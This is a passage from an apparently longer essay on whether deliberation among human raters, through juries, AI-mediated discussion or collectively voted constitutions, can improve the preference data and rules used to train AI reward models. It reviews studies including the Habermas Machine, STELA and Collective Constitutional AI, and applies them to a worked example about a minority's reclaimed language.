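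If two of the twelve jurors are from the minority, a ten-vote rule lets the other ten decide without answering them. A unanimity rule forces the others to engage with them, but it also lets two jurors who enjoy C block a rule against it. Researchers disagree about which voting rule gives more accurate verdicts. Unanimity has tended to do better in experiments, while a bare majority does best in some formal models.

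The best decision rule may depend on who is in the group. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker found that women generally had less voice and authority than men in group discussions. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority vote.

Discussion can also distort ratings directly. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports an experiment with more than 500 mock juries on punitive damages. When jurors rated how severely to punish a company, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. The same could happen to harm scores that a developer collects after a discussion, with borderline answers moving towards "harmless" or "very harmful" depending on which way the group leaned beforehand.

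Online juries show a similar tendency. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same jurors under new pseudonyms so they didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries judged similar cases as consistently as individuals did, but partly because the initial majority's opinion hardened each time. A jury's consistent verdicts are therefore weak evidence that its members considered the dissent.

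In *Digital Juries*, Fan and Zhang (2020) tested the use of juries to judge disputed social media posts. They put 82 people in groups of six and compared three procedures. In one, participants saw the platform's decision and its rationale. In another, jurors voted without talking. In the third, they talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting. Participants thought the juries were fairer and more legitimate than the platform's usual process, though not more effective, and they rated the jury that talked higher for care than the silent one. They disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform.

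These are opinions about a procedure, and they don't show that discussion improved the verdicts. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), people considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of users, and whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans about hypothetical juries that would review misleading posts. Respondents considered juries of ordinary people more legitimate when they were larger, politically balanced and able to discuss the case.

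### An AI mediator and the minority's objections

The largest experiment close to AI training used a language model to run the discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had five steps:

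1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the best few.
3. The members rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to them.
4. Each person privately criticises the winner, and the system drafts revised statements.
5. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

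Reward models for individuals thus help propose a statement, but real people can reject it, which the simulated jurors of Gordon and colleagues could not do. Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had been trained and were paid for good statements, but they weren't professionals.

The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

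To find how much weight the statements gave minority opinions, the researchers represented each text as a vector and measured where each statement fell between the majority and minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

Although the minority gained influence over the statement's wording, people more often moved towards the majority position. The initial majority gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. Good arguments may have persuaded minority members, or they may have given way once the statement acknowledged them. The researchers found no sign that people shifted more when they saw more majority-leaning statements, which counts against simple repetition as the cause.

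People can also endorse a statement without changing their minds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. In Tessler and colleagues' study, participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds. A reward model trained on their endorsements would learn what they find acceptable, which is more useful for setting a shared rule than for modeling personal taste.

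The minority's influence isn't guaranteed either. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that it holds only on average, and argues for voting rules that would guarantee it in every discussion. These rules would help the minority defend B, but if they protected every kind of view, they would also give supporters of C some influence over the result.

We can learn little from the experiment about content like C. The researchers chose questions that were unlikely to provoke offensive comments, and they warn that harmful opinions could lead to a harmful statement. The machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it doesn't inform participants either. People who wrongly believe that demeaning jokes never hurt anyone could therefore agree on a statement that says so.

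### Rules from discussion and rules from votes

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked people from historically marginalised groups to discuss a chatbot's answers. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two groups each for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Before the meeting, each person rated several conversations for appropriateness and gave reasons. In the moderated meeting, the group discussed each conversation, and members then rated it again anonymously.

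The researchers turned the discussions into 38 rules and compared them with rules that developers had written for three models. Some rules fell into more than one category. Harmlessness accounted for only 10.6% of the classifications for the participants' rules, compared with 30.5% to 73.3% for the developers' rules. Impartiality accounted for 21.3%, compared with 4.2% for one developer's rules and none for the other two.

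Participants' reasons could show a developer what to change in an answer, while a low score would have shown only that something was wrong. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry ruled out a scholarship. A participant worried that such an answer could put someone off higher education. In another, a chatbot blamed African Americans' underrepresentation in technology on unequal access to computers. A participant called this partly correct, but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

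*STELA* is better evidence that discussion brings out concerns than that it settles disputes. Each of its groups came from one community, and the researchers left out the most toxic conversations. They also kept a rule even if only one of the two researchers had noted it, so the 38 rules aren't all things everyone agreed on.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used votes instead. For Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, 1,002 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After moderators had removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. An algorithm sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and the researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

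$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated shares of each group that agree with it. They kept statements scoring at least 0.723, a cutoff they chose so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. They then trained a model on the public's constitution.

Most statements had wide support, but some divided the groups. Two examples were that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers left both out of the constitution.

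We can apply the formula to the worked example, with invented levels of support and the majority and minority as the two opinion groups.

| Proposed rule | Majority agreeing | Minority agreeing | All raters agreeing | Consensus score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Kept |
| Allow reclaimed language | 40% | 95% | 51% | 0.38 | Dropped |
| Never demean a group of people | 100% | 10% | 82% | 0.10 | Dropped |

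The score stops a majority from imposing its rules on a smaller group, but it also lets the smaller group veto protections for outsiders. The constitution would not cover B or C, and the model's behaviour on them would depend on the rest of its training.

The actual constitution includes principles against racism and hate speech, so neither opinion group rejected them. But moderators had removed hateful statements before the vote, and a small group that enjoyed demeaning jokes would probably have been counted as part of one of the two larger groups. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a public account of the project, describes these and other decisions as subjective. Participants could vote on one another's proposals but had little chance to exchange reasons.

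### When disagreement carries knowledge

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, object to methods that aim only for agreement. They argue that disagreement can improve what a group knows, even on questions that aren't matters of taste. It is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on experience that only some people have. They imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's answer because she knows of another dataset that would reveal the person's identity. If raters work alone and the majority decides, her warning looks like an error.

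Fazelpour and Fleisher use standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, to identify whose disagreement is likely to reflect knowledge. The theory's first claim is that what people are in a position to know depends partly on their social situation. The second is that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically with others about the oppression a group faces and resisting it. The third is that having this standpoint can make people better at recognising certain facts, such as when apparent praise repeats a harmful stereotype.

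On this view, belonging to a group doesn't by itself give anyone its standpoint, and outsiders can sometimes gain it by working with the group. A developer who recruits ten more raters from the group that C demeans may therefore learn less than one who works with that group's community organisations. This is a useful correction to filling quotas, but somebody has to decide who has achieved a standpoint, and, as Okin warned, leaders may not speak for all their members. Recruiting both leaders and ordinary members would let the developer see where they differ.

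The theory supports treating the minority's dissent about B as evidence, because minority raters may know from experience how they use the word, but it doesn't support treating their enjoyment of C the same way.

Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest two ways to make disagreement more useful without long discussions. The first is to have raters give reasons and respond to objections. People who expect a challenge look for better evidence, and their tendency to defend their own side can help the group if the other side defends its view too. The second is to control whose views each rater hears. A developer could show each minority rater a written objection from a member of the third group, and show majority raters the minority's explanation of B, without putting 100 people in one conversation.

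Both suggestions are plausible, and the deliberative poll and the Colorado groups show that it matters whom people deliberate with. But Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on research about teams and problem-solving and ran no experiment on reward models. Nobody has yet shown which pattern of contact produces better training data when a preference conflicts with a safety norm.

### What a reward model can learn from a discussion

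Deliberation can give a developer reasons, revised ratings or agreed rules. Reasons help because a choice between two answers could have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase in English, while a longer one asks what the unfamiliar words mean. A rater preferred the longer answer because the shorter one seemed dismissive, not because of the difference in length.

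Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such reasons, along with people's general statements about AI, into a constitution. Survey participants preferred it to one inferred mainly from choices, though models trained on the two performed about the same on benchmarks. The researchers also found that people's reasons for ordinary choices contain little about safety, because dangerous requests are rare and existing models already avoid many harmful answers. Developers who want people's reasons about C therefore need to ask for them directly.

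Written reasons could also help distinguish raters who prefer a response out of contempt from those who like its clever wording. But raters who know that the developer will discount contempt may learn to praise the wording instead.

Revised ratings can change a reward model even if most people keep their original view. Suppose the 20 minority raters hear from the third group, and some change their ranking from C, B, A to B, A, C. If the developer trains one group reward model on all 20, it ranks B first once seven have switched, with Borda counts of 0.62 for B and 0.60 for C. A pooled reward model for all 100 raters would still choose the neutral answer A, unless 31 of the 80 majority raters also came to prefer B to A. The developer could still use a clustering algorithm to find the 13 minority raters who prefer C and train a separate reward model for them.

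The developer should keep both the original and revised ratings, and ask the raters again a few weeks later. If the seven return to C when asked alone, the discussion may have changed what they were willing to admit rather than what they wanted.

Agreed rules suit a cost model or a written policy better than a group reward model, because the rules govern what everyone may receive. But they need to be more detailed than the rules most public exercises produce. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and a constitution that favours both free expression and respect doesn't specify how to handle B.

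### Where discussion fails

People with more status can dominate a discussion even when everyone has an equal vote. Private written comments, as in the Habermas Machine, reduce this problem, but they don't help people who never take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The training data would lack the views of those who stay away.

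Raters also don't have time to deliberate over thousands of comparisons. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because an AI mediator still leaves participants with a lot to read and write. That would save effort, but revising a representative's position doesn't change the mind of the person it represents, so the developer would have to check the revised position with that person before treating it as a preference.

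Discussion also burdens the people the content targets more than other participants. Members of the third group would have to explain why C hurts them to people who enjoy it, perhaps repeatedly. Written or recorded testimony would spare them some of this, but they couldn't answer new objections.

Some conflicts remain after everyone has heard the arguments. When Tessler and colleagues ran their process with a representative sample of 200 people, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change. Information is most likely to help with a disputed harm such as B, where the two sides disagree partly about facts. It may also help in the fasting example, if members hear from people who have recovered from eating disorders, although good arguments may not change a preference that comes from an illness. It is least likely to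 sway a rater who understands that C hurts people and enjoys it for that reason.

For such cases, *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) argues that an AI system needn't represent harmful or oppressive perspectives as equal participants in deliberation, and can treat them as risks to guard against. Someone must still decide which perspectives are harmful or oppressive, and a careless developer could include the minority's defence of B. The developer can reduce that danger by hearing the minority's reasons before deciding, without giving supporters of C a veto over the third group's protection.
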